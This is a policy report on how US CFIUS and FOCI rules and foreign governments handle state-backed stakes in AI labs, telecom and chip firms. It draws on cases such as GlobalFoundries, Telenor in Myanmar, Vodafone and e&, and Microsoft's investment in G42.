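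CFIUS rarely stops a deal outright. According to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a review of the committee's own statistics, CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, made up of 140 short declarations and 207 full notices. Filing was mandatory for 51 of the declarations. The committee attached conditions to 25 of the notices, or about one in eight. Companies abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or they would not accept the ones it proposed. Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 18 notices, behind only those from China and Japan.

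### The fast track for trusted investors

President Trump asked in February 2025 for faster treatment of investors from friendly countries. The Treasury announced a Known Investor Program that May and tested it with a small group of frequent filers in the second half of the year. In September 2026, an official expected the full program to begin in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

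The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) describes a program in which investors would fill in a long questionnaire before they have a deal to report. To qualify, an investor would need to have at least three CFIUS filings in the past three years and expect another within twelve months. An adversary government could not hold more than 10% of the investor, and none of its directors or officers could be a national of an adversary country such as China. The investor would also have to disclose its ties to foreign governments and everyone who holds more than 5% of it.

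One proposed criterion excludes investors that use equipment from companies on certain US blacklists. Huawei is on one of these lists, and its equipment is common in Gulf telecom networks. Read literally, the criterion could exclude a Gulf fund because of the equipment in its offices, so the Treasury may have to soften the criterion if it wants such funds to take part.

The programme would speed up reviews without deciding their outcome. The Treasury Department's *CFIUS Known Investor Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the committee's jurisdiction stays the same. A trusted fund that wanted an observer's seat at a lab would still face any review the seat triggered, but the government would start that review knowing more about the fund's owners.

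### What FOCI tests, and the form behind it

FOCI has no minimum ownership percentage either. Under eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a US company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has used it, to direct or decide the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. A company under FOCI can't get access to classified information until it fixes the problem. One that already has a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates a fix, provided classified information is not at risk.

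For defence contractors, the process starts with submitting a form, the SF 328, to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The February 2026 version has nine questions, and a "yes" to any of them opens a review, according to Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*. Earlier versions asked about foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. The 2025 revision added a supplement for senior managers who also hold positions at foreign organisations, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *New More Comprehensive Standard Form SF 328 Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*.

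The agency weighs the answers together with the sensitivity of the work, any state ownership and any record of espionage against the United States. If foreign ownership is the problem, it has five standard remedies, which the table lists from the mildest to the strictest:

| Remedy | When it fits | What the foreign owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner can't elect a director and has no right to a board seat | Its shares; the board certifies that it can keep the owner away from secrets and from influence over classified work |
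| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to board representation but does not control the company | Its director, alongside at least one independent US citizen with a clearance |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | A minority of board seats and a voice in the business |
| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Its shares, while US citizens with clearances cast the votes |
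| Voting trust | The owner effectively controls the company | A financial interest only; US trustees take legal title |

The agency must approve the outside directors, proxy holders and trustees, who can't have had earlier ties to the company or its foreign owner.

A foreign owner can make its company eligible for more classified work by giving up influence over it. Under a special security agreement, the company needs a separate finding that its access to the most sensitive categories of information serves the national interest. The stricter proxy agreements and voting trusts don't require this finding because the owner no longer has a say in how the company is run.

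FOCI rules also include remedies for influence that doesn't come from shares. The agency can ask a company to end or change a foreign loan, reduce its income from abroad, or show that it could survive without its foreign backers. CFIUS's definition doesn't address financial dependence as directly.

Anthropic evidently passed this test, since it had foreign shareholders when it got its Top Secret clearance.

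### The plan to check unclassified contracts

Checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) have historically covered only companies that hold a facility clearance (Friedman, Nagel and colleagues, *Got It Covered?*, 2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending them to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. Under the draft (Federal Register, 2026), bidders would file an SF 328, a form that discloses foreign interests, and name their beneficial owners, the people or companies that ultimately own them. A winning bidder that the Pentagon considered risky would have 90 days to carry out an agreed remedy.

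The workload would be large, since the Pentagon estimated that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, assuming two bidders for each of 3,774 winning firms and five subcontractors for each bidder. Industry groups objected through their joint council, CODSIA (2026), which asked for a pilot, a more flexible deadline and more capacity at DCSA before the rule takes effect. They also opposed holding lead contractors strictly responsible for their subcontractors' owners.

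Comments on the proposed rule closed on 6 July, and the Pentagon had not issued a final rule by September, according to King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*. Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) reports that Congress was meanwhile considering further changes.

The rule might not apply to the labs even if it becomes final. It exempts commercial products and services unless a senior official decides that a contract puts national security at risk, and a lab could argue that its standard chatbot is commercial. The $200 million agreements of July 2025 were also "other transactions", a flexible type of prototype deal that mostly falls outside the regulations the Pentagon proposed to amend.

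### A 3% stake, step by step

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a Gulf state buys 3% of an American lab in non-voting stock. The lab is a TID business and has a facility clearance. A year later the fund asks for a board observer seat, and then for regular briefings on how the lab trains its models.

| Step | CFIUS | FOCI |
|---|---|---|
| The fund buys 3%, with accounts and budgets but no other rights | Nothing to file and probably nothing to review | The lab may have to report the stake; a board resolution would probably be enough |
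| The fund gets an observer's seat | Reviewable; filing is mandatory if the lab's technology needs an export licence for the fund's country | The lab reports the change; DCSA may want the observer kept out of some meetings |
| The fund gets technical briefings | Reviewable even without the seat, if the briefings contain important non-public technical information | DCSA may require a plan for controlling what the fund learns |
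| The fund gets a veto over large government contracts | Probably control, despite the 3% | The lab could lose access to secrets until it removes the veto or adopts a strict remedy |

At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a first purchase of 3% would cost the fund almost $29 billion. The fund still would not have to file under the state-ownership rule, because the rule is based on voting rights and the fund has none.

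The lab may have to disclose the purchase anyway. The SF 328 has long asked about foreign holders of 5% or more of any class of a company's shares. If non-voting stock made up 30% of the lab's shares, the fund would own a tenth of that class:

**3% ÷ 30% = 10%**

Splitting the deal into stages doesn't help the fund avoid CFIUS review, because a change in an existing shareholder's rights can trigger review just as a new purchase can. If the technology rule applies, the lab must wait at least 30 days after filing before it admits the observer, unless CFIUS finishes its review sooner.

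The content of the briefings matters more than their frequency. Financial results don't count as technical information, but an unpublished training method might if someone would need it to build a critical technology. Sharing controlled technology with foreigners can require a separate export licence.

Suppose the fund's chairman instead phones the lab's chief executive and mentions both next year's funding round and a rival state that the lab plans to serve. Nothing obviously triggers either procedure, because the fund has gained no new right.

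### GlobalFoundries: a majority owner in Abu Dhabi

The Pentagon has bought sensitive technology from a company that a foreign state owned outright. The company, GlobalFoundries, began in 2009, when the chip designer AMD spun off its factories with money from Abu Dhabi, and by 2012 the emirate owned all of it. In October 2014, GlobalFoundries agreed to take over IBM's chip factories in New York and Vermont. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them because the business was losing money.

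For about a decade, IBM had been the Pentagon's only trusted source of its most advanced custom chips. The Pentagon could therefore accept an Emirati owner or look for another American manufacturer, but no obvious one was available. CFIUS cleared the deal, which closed in July 2015. The next year, the Pentagon signed a supply agreement that ran until 2023.

A company with an owner that large can get classified access only under one of the three stricter FOCI ownership remedies, or a combination of them. These can stop the owner from seeing secrets or interfering with a contract, but they don't oblige it to keep investing. In 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up developing the most advanced generation of chips, which would have cost billions of dollars, and in 2019 it agreed to sell the New York factory it had acquired from IBM. There is no sign that Abu Dhabi wanted to harm the Pentagon, and both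 decisions made commercial sense. But they left the Pentagon with a trusted supplier that no longer tried to match the world's best chips.

The Pentagon continued to buy from GlobalFoundries. Mubadala kept more than 80% of the company when it listed its shares in 2021, and in September 2023 the Pentagon gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion. A supplier mostly owned by a foreign state can evidently be acceptable if its factories are in the United States, the government can insulate the sensitive work from the owner, and the alternatives are poor.

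### Rain AI and the Saudi stake

Rain AI, a Californian start-up, was designing chips that imitate features of the brain. In 2022 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led Rain's $25 million funding round. Sam Altman had also invested in the company, and in 2019 OpenAI had signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy $51 million of Rain's chips.

Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that CFIUS had made Prosperity7 sell its shares. Grep VC, a Silicon Valley firm, bought them. The committee gave no public reasons, so it isn't clear whether it objected to the fund's rights, the technology or the risk that Saudi Arabia would share what it learned with China.

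The investment in Rain was tiny by the standards of a frontier lab, and the forced sale came more than a year later. A start-up that takes state money can lose that investor even after receiving the money. In 2025 the press reported that Rain was looking for a buyer after failing to raise another round. The forced sale may have made fundraising harder, but many chip start-ups struggle even when CFIUS hasn't intervened.

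The US government's attitude to Saudi money soon changed, although the regulations on control and minority stakes did not. In early 2026 Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state investment fund, invested $3 billion in xAI, 120 times the size of Rain's whole round. Humain's xAI shares became SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged. At the merger's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, $3 billion would buy about 0.24% of the combined company.

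The two deals are hard to compare because Humain's rights in xAI may have been narrower than Prosperity7's in Rain, and the public doesn't know what either received. But the Trump administration had by then made Saudi investment part of its AI diplomacy, so foreign policy probably explains at least some of the difference.

### Chinese investors in SpaceX

SpaceX launches American spy satellites, so the government has a strong interest in who SpaceX's shareholders are. ProPublica reported in March 2025 that SpaceX had been willing to accept Chinese investors if their money came through the Cayman Islands or another offshore centre. The evidence came from Delaware court records in a lawsuit over a failed investment. In 2021 the Chinese company Leo Group planned to invest $50 million in SpaceX through an American fund manager, Iqbaljit Kahlon. SpaceX's finance chief had the deal cancelled after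 Leo announced it in China.

In October 2025 ProPublica published further testimony from Kahlon, who said that some Chinese investors held SpaceX shares directly. The amounts are unknown. US law doesn't ban Chinese investors from owning small stakes in defence contractors, and none of the reports showed that the investors had received technical information or influenced the company. In February 2026 two Democratic senators asked the Pentagon to look into the holdings.

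Even a harmless offshore fund can make the government's job harder, because the form asks a company about its foreign owners and the company may know only the fund's name. In *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, a submission to the Treasury from a hawkish Washington think tank, Swift and Soh (2026) consider this the central weakness of CFIUS. They fear that the fast track will gather information mainly from investors who have little to hide.

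In 2015 the Chinese group Fosun bought Wright USA, which insured CIA and FBI staff and held personal details of tens of thousands of them. CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, examined the purchase only afterwards. In 2016 Canyon Bridge, a new Silicon Valley firm, offered $1.3 billion for the chip company Lattice Semiconductor. The money turned out to come from the Chinese state, and President Trump blocked the deal in 2017.

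Both cases involved takeovers, so the rules on control were broad enough, but the government lacked information about the buyer. Swift and Soh's main remedy is a register where officials could look up companies' real owners. This would help with hidden shareholders like those in SpaceX, but it would do little about MGX or Humain, whose owners are already known.

### Peter Thiel's stake in a German drone maker

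Politicians can also distrust a private investor from an allied country. Peter Thiel, the American billionaire who co-founded Palantir, was an early backer of Stark, a German attack-drone start-up founded in 2024. When the German defence ministry wanted to order from Stark in early 2026, members of parliament from several parties asked how much of the company Thiel owned and what he could decide. They were uneasy about his hostile remarks about democracy and his links to the Trump administration.

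Germany's investment law would not have helped them much. It generally requires a review of foreign stakes in arms makers once they reach 10% of the votes. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius said Thiel's holding was below that and gave him no influence over the company's operations.

But parliament also had a say, because its budget committee must approve defence purchases above €25 million. In February 2026 the committee approved initial orders of roughly €270 million each from Stark and its competitor Helsing. It also cut the ceiling on later orders, which would have exceeded €4 billion in total. Concern about Thiel may have contributed to the lower ceiling, but so did doubts about committing so much money to drones that the army had hardly tested.

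Lawmakers asked about Thiel, an owner the formal rules didn't cover, and got an answer before any money was spent, but they didn't make him sell his stake. Someone who distrusts his politics would not find it very reassuring that the stake is a single-digit percentage if Stark hopes he will invest again.

### Do the tests miss informal dependence?

Critics can object that both procedures assess the power an investor already has, while a lab may defer to an investor because it needs more money from them. The 3% example supports this objection, since a fund could put $29 billion into a lab without a CFIUS filing, and the lab's managers could then spend the next year trying not to offend it.

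The wording of the rules gives the government room to act when it distrusts a supplier's owners. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) defines control to include control by "other means" than those it lists, and the rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cover power that a foreign interest has never used. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can tell a company to show that it would survive without foreign money, which is close to testing whether the company depends on that money.

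This flexibility has limits. CFIUS reviews transactions, so it has nothing to review when a fund declines to join a funding round. FOCI rules protect classified information and contracts, and a lab would put neither at risk by turning away a rival Gulf state or dropping a paragraph from a policy paper to please an investor. The objection therefore seems right about a lab's choice of customers and its public positions, but only partly right about its classified work.

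Opponents of broader tests reply that the labs need the money to pay for computing power. If every state-backed stake needed approval, funds might invest elsewhere, and the labs would rely more on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies would then have more leverage because they would be harder to replace.

Delay has a price too. Suppose a lab expects $10 billion from a fund and has to borrow the money at 9% while it waits:

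| Length of wait | Interest on $10bn at 9% | Share of the investment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (short declaration) | About $74m | 0.7% |
| 90 days (full notice and investigation) | About $222m | 2.2% |

These costs are noticeable but unlikely to drive away a fund that wants to invest. They are probably overestimates, since a lab can file early and plan around the wait. There is also little evidence that reviews deter foreign investment in general. The Treasury says CFIUS approved more than 90% of the deals it reviewed over the past five years, and Gulf investment in American labs grew after the Rain case. However, these figures leave out investors who never tried to invest.

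The reply works best against a ban or a broad approval requirement. It is much weaker against a duty to report large state-backed stakes, including non-voting ones, because a fund that discloses its stake can still invest. Governments can also set conditions on minority holdings without forbidding them, as Britain and Spain did with Gulf investments in telecom companies. Officials would learn from a report how much money a lab had taken from one state, though they would still have to guess how much more it hoped to get.

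## What happened when states owned part of telecom and cloud companies?

Phone companies and cloud providers faced these conflicts before the frontier labs did. In four of the five cases below, a government was uneasy about foreign owners or their ties to China but allowed the deal, usually on conditions. In the fifth, Myanmar's military rulers made demands of Telenor, a company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, and Telenor left the country.

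### Vodafone and the Emirati group e&

The government of the United Arab Emirates owns most of Emirates Telecommunications Group, which trades as e&. *Minority Stakes* (Fearns, 2024) dates e&'s first purchase of Vodafone shares to May 2022. A year later, e& held 14.6% of the British company, and the two signed a strategic relationship agreement. Vodafone announced that e&'s chief executive would join its board for as long as e& kept that holding. If e& went above 20%, it could nominate another director, who had to be independent of e&. The companies also planned to work together on network technology.

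The agreement between e& and Vodafone would run for at least two years. It included a lock-up and a standstill, which normally limits how many more shares an investor can buy, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Advises e& on the Formation of a Strategic Relationship with Vodafone*.

Britain objected more to Emirates Telecommunications Group's agreement with Vodafone than to its shares in the company. The share thresholds in Britain's National Security and Investment Act start above 25%, but ministers can also act when a deal lets an investor materially influence a company's policy, and they decided that this one did. Their order, the UK Government's *The rights and interests conferred to Emirates Telecommunications Group Company PJSC* (2024), raises concerns because Vodafone supports the government's telecom programmes at home and abroad, helps with national cyber security, and supplies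 many central departments, some of them for national security work. The law firm Travers Smith adds that Vodafone holds subsea cables between Britain and the United States.

The order took effect on 24 January 2024, eight months after the companies announced the agreement. It required them to:

- notify the government about changes to the agreement or its termination
- follow rules on who sits on Vodafone's board and its committees, and on what the committees do
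- set up a national security committee to oversee sensitive work

The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, called the measures proportionate and the law "entirely country-agnostic" (Dowden (2024), in *2024 Statement on Emirates Telecommunications Group Company PJSC*). The published order doesn't explain who would sit on the committee or what counts as sensitive. It also doesn't take away e&'s board seat or limit its shareholding. Its purpose was apparently to keep e& away from government work while leaving it a normal shareholder's influence over the rest of the business. The published terms would not have prevented e& from asking Vodafone to avoid a commercial deal with a rival Gulf state, for example.

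Britain used the same remedy again within months. Alliance News' *UK government approves Vodafone Three merger with conditions* reports that the government required a national security committee for the merger of Vodafone's British business with Three, which belonged to the Hong Kong group CK Hutchison. This one included a technical group to monitor cyber, physical and staff security.

In July 2026, after a review of its foreign investments, e& ended its partnership with Vodafone, withdrew its director and agreed to sell all its shares for $5.95 billion, or about $1.51 each (e&, 2026). The buyer was a company owned by the family group of Xavier Niel, a French telecom billionaire. By then the stake was 16.21%. Most of the increase could have come from Vodafone's share buybacks, which raised the percentage held by anyone who didn't sell.

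Niel's company also needed regulatory clearance. Telecompaper's *E& completes Vodafone stake sale for nearly USD 6 bln in cash* reports that a group of banks took the shares in the meantime. There is no sign that Britain pushed e& out. But e& left about three years after calling the relationship strategic, which is a useful warning for a company that counts on a state investor for the long term.

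### Telefónica, Saudi Arabia's STC and the Spanish state

In September 2023, Saudi Telecom Company (STC) announced that it had acquired 9.9% of Telefónica, Spain's largest phone company, for €2.1 billion. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns 62% of STC, according to El Cronista's *El Gobierno autoriza a STC aumentar su participación en Telefónica al 9,9%*. STC had bought only 4.9% as shares. It held the other 5% through financial instruments that rose and fell in value with Telefónica's shares but carried no votes until STC converted them into shares.

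The Saudi company STC needed the Spanish government's permission to raise its stake in Telefónica to 9.9% because Spain counts Telefónica as a defence service provider (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Spain Gives Green Light for Saudi STC to Raise Stake in Telefonica*). The purchase would make STC the largest shareholder (Data Center Dynamics, *STC secures Spanish govt approval to snap up 9.9% stake in Telefónica*). STC said it did not want control or a majority stake.

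Senior Spanish officials initially opposed the increase. In December 2023 the government ordered SEPI, the state's industrial holding company, to buy up to 10% of Telefónica, and SEPI reached that level the following May. It spent €2,384 million, about 12% more per percentage point than STC had paid:

**€2,384m ÷ 10 = €238m per point; €2,100m ÷ 9.9 = €212m per point**

SEPI's €2.4 billion bought shares that pay dividends and can be sold, so the cost of security was whatever Spain loses by having its money in Telefónica instead of somewhere else. Criteria, the Spanish holding company that controls CaixaBank, also raised its stake, to 9.99% (MEA Tech Watch's *Spanish Government Approves STC Group’s Stake Increase in Telefonica to 9.97%* (2024)). Together, SEPI and Criteria could now outvote STC by two to one.

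On 28 November 2024, six months after SEPI had completed its purchase, Spain's cabinet let STC convert its financial instruments into shares and raise its stake in Telefónica to 9.97%. STC also gained the right to nominate a director, according to Zawya's *stc Group receives approval from the Spanish Council of Ministers*. The economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, said STC had accepted conditions to protect Telefónica's strategic autonomy and critical infrastructure. The government did not disclose those conditions, according to RCR Wireless' *Spain approves STC's stake increase in Telefónica*.

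The conditions are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they or SEPI's shares did more to reassure the government. The timing suggests the shares mattered. Conditions could limit what STC did, but the state needed a stake to have a vote if Telefónica's other shareholders sided with STC.

Spain had bought its Telefónica shares as a counterweight to a foreign state, but it soon used them to help change the company's leadership. In January 2025, less than a year after Spain completed the purchase, Telefónica's board replaced its chairman, José María Álvarez-Pallete, with Marc Murtra, who had chaired Indra, a defence company in which SEPI is the largest shareholder. The Spanish press reported that the government had pushed for the change and that Criteria and STC, the foreign state's company, had supported it. STC's chief executive joined the board the next month.

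### Telenor and the demands of Myanmar's junta

The Norwegian state owns 54% of Telenor, which started a mobile network in Myanmar in 2014 and had about 18 million customers there by 2021. The military seized power on 1 February that year. It wanted phone companies to hand over records of past calls and locations, and to let it intercept calls and messages live.

The authorities had asked for records before the coup too. Telenor's own figures appear in the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025), a ruling by the Norwegian body that handles complaints under the OECD's voluntary guidelines for multinational companies:

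| Year | Requests for customers' past data | Telenor complied with |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 70 | 86% |
| 2020 | 97 | 94% |
| 2021 | 153 | 96% |

After the coup, Telenor complied with every such request from the junta. One request can cover several people, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK counted about 1,300 affected customers.

Telenor bought, installed and tested equipment for live interception but refused to turn it on. European and Norwegian sanctions had covered such equipment since 2018, and Telenor said that operating it would also breach its values. Its head of Asia said the company was selling its Myanmar unit to avoid breaking EU sanctions after "continued pressure" from the junta (Potkin, 2021, *Norway's Telenor says Myanmar unit sale plan followed junta's pressure*).

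The sanctions may explain part of the difference. They legally barred Telenor from enabling interception, whereas its own rules on past data left room for judgement, and managers facing threats to their staff chose to comply. However, Telenor has said it would probably have activated the interception equipment if the military had threatened its employees over it, so the legal ban might not have prevented interception.

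The company considered several ways out, all with severe risks for its customers and its 734 employees in Myanmar:

| Option | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Stay | Telenor would have had to activate the interception equipment |
| Close the business in an orderly way | The licence required another 12 months of operation |
| Switch off the network and leave | 18 million customers, as well as banks and hospitals, would have lost service |
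| Sell | The buyer would get the customers' data and the interception equipment |

Telenor chose to sell, and in July 2021 it announced a $105 million deal with M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. The price was less than $6 per customer. Telenor argued that deleting the data first was too dangerous because its data centre was in an area under martial law. Deletion would have taken a long time, the military would probably have noticed, and employees could have faced execution.

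The junta then made its approval conditional on a local majority owner. M1 chose Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar group known for its links to the military. According to a letter from Norway's trade ministry, Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet's *Spørsmål fra Kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar* (2025), the group bought 49% of the company M1 had set up for the purchase and was to buy another 31% once the deal closed, for a total of 80%. Telenor said it took no part in the talks over these shares and that its consultants had found no sanctions on the group. The United States sanctioned the group in early 2024, nearly two years after the sale closed.

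### Was the sale responsible?

The contact point criticised Telenor for having no plan to leave Myanmar until after the coup, although the military had never given up its power and had shown its brutality when it persecuted the Rohingya in 2017. During the crisis, Telenor systematically put its employees ahead of its customers, which the contact point found inconsistent with the OECD guidelines. The sale contract also didn't require the buyer to have human rights policies.

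Telenor (2025) replied that an employer cannot give instructions that put its employees' lives at direct risk. It added that the contact point had not taken confidential information into account, and that planning a responsible exit before entering a country had not been part of international standards until 2022 or 2023.

The argument about employees' lives is strong for the months after the coup, and the contact point had no access to the security assessments behind it. The argument is weaker for Telenor's earlier decisions. The company could have stored less data, planned its exit or not installed the interception equipment when its staff were in much less danger, though it might have lost its licence as a result.

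Criminal and civil courts may now have to rule on Telenor's conduct. On 15 September 2026, Norwegian police raided the company's headquarters and announced that they were investigating whether it had aided crimes against humanity by repeatedly handing over data (The Straits Times, *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar*, 2026). Police also suspect a sanctions offence, because the sale included the surveillance equipment and the foreign ministry had not approved it. NTB's *Myanmar-saken* reports that Telenor has the formal status of a charged suspect, which in Norway comes well before any decision to prosecute. Police have not charged any individuals.

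Two days later a Norwegian court allowed a class action over at least 1,253 phone numbers. The claimants want about €9,000 per customer, at least 130 million kroner in total, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. They link the data to the arrest and execution of Zeya Thaw, a prominent opponent of the junta. Telenor denies liability and has appealed against the decision to hear the claims together, according to *Telenor's role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar* by SOMO, a Dutch research group that supports the claimants. The contact point could not establish whether the data had led to harm in particular cases, but it thought the data could have helped the authorities identify people.

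### What Norway did as the majority owner

The Norwegian state held 54% of Telenor's shares and could have elected directors who would take a different view, but ministers chose to ask questions instead. *Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar* (2026), another letter to parliament from the trade ministry (Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet), describes several dozen meetings and other contacts about Myanmar between the coup and the sale. Officials asked whether Telenor could delete customer data, switch off the network or find an alternative to selling. They gave no instructions, because Norwegian ownership policy leaves business decisions to the board and management.

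The ministry also argued that if it had ordered Telenor to delete the data and the junta had punished the staff, the Norwegian state might have been legally responsible. Critics saw this as an owner avoiding a decision. Myanmar Now's *Norwegian government distances itself from Telenor's Myanmar exit* quotes one critic who thought the company should have refused to hand over data and accepted the risks.

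The questions could still have had an effect, since a chief executive who hears the same question from the majority owner at several meetings will probably take it seriously. Outsiders can't judge how much effect they had, because the ministry has refused to give parliament its records of the conversations. It argues that companies would stop speaking openly if they expected the records to be published. NewsinEnglish.no (2026) reports that the head of the responsible parliamentary committee has called for the state auditor to get involved.

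### T-Mobile, Sprint and their parents' Huawei equipment

T-Mobile US and Sprint agreed to merge in April 2018, in a deal worth about $26 billion. Deutsche Telekom owned roughly 63% of T-Mobile, and the German state, partly through its development bank, owned about 32% of Deutsche Telekom. SoftBank, a private-sector Japanese group, owned about 85% of Sprint. CFIUS had to clear the merger.

The main worry was that Deutsche Telekom and SoftBank both used Huawei equipment in their home countries. US officials considered Huawei a spying risk and were urging allies to drop it. T-Mobile's chief executive, John Legere, told Congress that his company used no network equipment from Huawei or ZTE, China's two big suppliers, and would not use any for 5G.

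The government had addressed Huawei equipment in an earlier Sprint deal. When SoftBank bought Sprint in 2013, the companies let the government approve a director responsible for national security. They also gave it the right to have certain equipment removed from Clearwire, a network Sprint was taking over, which used Huawei technology. Those promises covered networks in the United States, where officials could check that the companies kept them.

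In 2018 the pressure extended to the parents' home countries. That December, Reuters cited people familiar with the talks as saying that US officials had been pressing Deutsche Telekom to stop using Huawei. Reuters also reported that the merging companies believed an offer by both parents to stop would help the deal get clearance. Deutsche Telekom said publicly that it was reviewing its purchasing. CFIUS cleared the merger within days, and T-Mobile signed a national security agreement with the government. The full agreement is not public, and no published document requires either parent to remove Huawei equipment abroad.

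SoftBank moved away from Huawei in May 2019, when it chose Nokia and Ericsson for its 5G network. But Japan had decided in December 2018 to keep Huawei out of government purchases, so SoftBank also had a domestic reason to switch.

Deutsche Telekom was much slower. In January 2019, a month after the clearance, Bloomberg reported on an internal paper in which the company warned that removing Huawei would delay 5G in Europe by at least two years. In July 2024, Deutsche Telekom and Germany's other mobile operators agreed with the German government to remove critical Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace critical management systems in the rest of those networks by the end of 2029. Any informal promise Deutsche Telekom made in 2018 did not lead to a quick removal.

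The written agreement had more force. In August 2024 CFIUS disclosed that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaking it, the largest penalty the committee had announced up to then. CFIUS found that in 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger. The fine was less than 0.1% of its 2023 revenue of $78.6 billion, so the publicity may have hurt more than the payment. The government could fine T-Mobile because the company had signed specific obligations in the United States, but it had no similar way to punish Deutsche Telekom for keeping its German antennas.

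### Microsoft's investment in G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that had just helped to found MGX. Microsoft took a minority stake of undisclosed size, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. This time an American company was buying into a foreign one, but the US government still worried about G42's backers. Mubadala is a shareholder, and G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs MGX.

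American officials objected mainly to G42's ties with China. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. The department could put pressure on the company because it wanted advanced American chips, which needed an export licence to go to the UAE.

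G42 began removing Chinese hardware before the Microsoft deal. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not work with both sides. Its investment fund said in February 2024 that it had sold its stakes in China. Later press reports said that some of the Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company also chaired by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, so he still oversaw them. A condition that names one company may do little if the same person also runs another company that can take over its holdings.

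The two companies also signed what they call the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. They consulted the American and Emirati governments while developing it, but its published descriptions mainly set out the companies' duties on cyber and physical security, export controls, customer checks, data protection and responsible use of AI. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

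Microsoft would help to police G42, a company in which it had invested $1.5 billion. It had a strong reason to keep G42 compliant, because both companies could have lost their export licences over a scandal. It had less reason to report a small breach that nobody else had noticed. In July 2024 two senior House Republicans asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42 before the partnership went further.

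The US government granted the licences in stages:

| Date | What the government allowed |
|---|---|
| By early 2025 | Microsoft brought in chips equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft could ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 itself could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much more powerful GB300 chips |

Microsoft published the figures for its own chips in November 2025, along with a plan to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including the G42 stake. It said the chips would run models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own.

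The licence for G42 was a bigger change than another shipment to Microsoft, because until then the main safeguard had been that an American company ran the data centres. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE had announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, which G42 is building. OpenAI is a partner in the first large project there, Stargate UAE. In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates AI supply chains. Microsoft planned to bring another 200 megawatts of capacity online with a G42 subsidiary by the end of the year.

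G42 gave up its direct Chinese ties and got American chips, so in that sense the bargain worked for both sides. It is less clear that the assurance agreement caused the growing trust. The Trump administration wanted to sell American technology to the Gulf, and in November 2025 it gave Saudi Arabia's Humain the same allowance as G42, although Humain was not part of Microsoft's agreement.

### Can a lab leave a country more easily than Telenor could?

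Telenor needed a licence, masts, a data centre and local staff to serve Myanmar. The junta could threaten the staff, stop executives from leaving the country and refuse a buyer it disliked. A lab that sells access to its model over the internet doesn't need a licence, infrastructure or staff in most of the countries it serves, so it can close a government's account from abroad. OpenAI cut off access to its API from China in July 2024. Cloud companies can also cut off a single customer, as Microsoft did to a military unit in 2025.

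A lab loses much of this freedom if it gives a government its own copy of the model. The court in California found that Anthropic could not switch off the Claude models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Local data centres have a similar effect. If an Emirati agency demanded users' records from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the machines and the people running them would be within its reach, much as Telenor's were in Myanmar. Dario Amodei's 2025 decision to take Gulf money but build no data centres there looks sensible, because in a confrontation with the host government, buildings and staff would expose Anthropic to more pressure than a small Gulf shareholding would.

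Old records are a danger even when a company has no local staff. Myanmar's junta got its information mostly from data that Telenor already held, and conversations with a chatbot can reveal far more than a call log. Telenor said its local staff could not delete customer data without breaking Myanmar's law, but a lab can usually store conversations abroad or delete them early.

Governments may also be more suspicious of a lab's owners because the lab can withdraw its model. If one of Vodafone's foreign shareholders fell out with Britain, the company's British masts would still be there, and ministers could pass emergency laws to keep them running. But a lab could cut off access overnight to a model that runs on servers abroad. A defence ministry might therefore care more about who can influence a lab than about who owns part of a phone network, even if the lab's investor holds a smaller stake.

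### Which of the governments' remedies would work for a lab?

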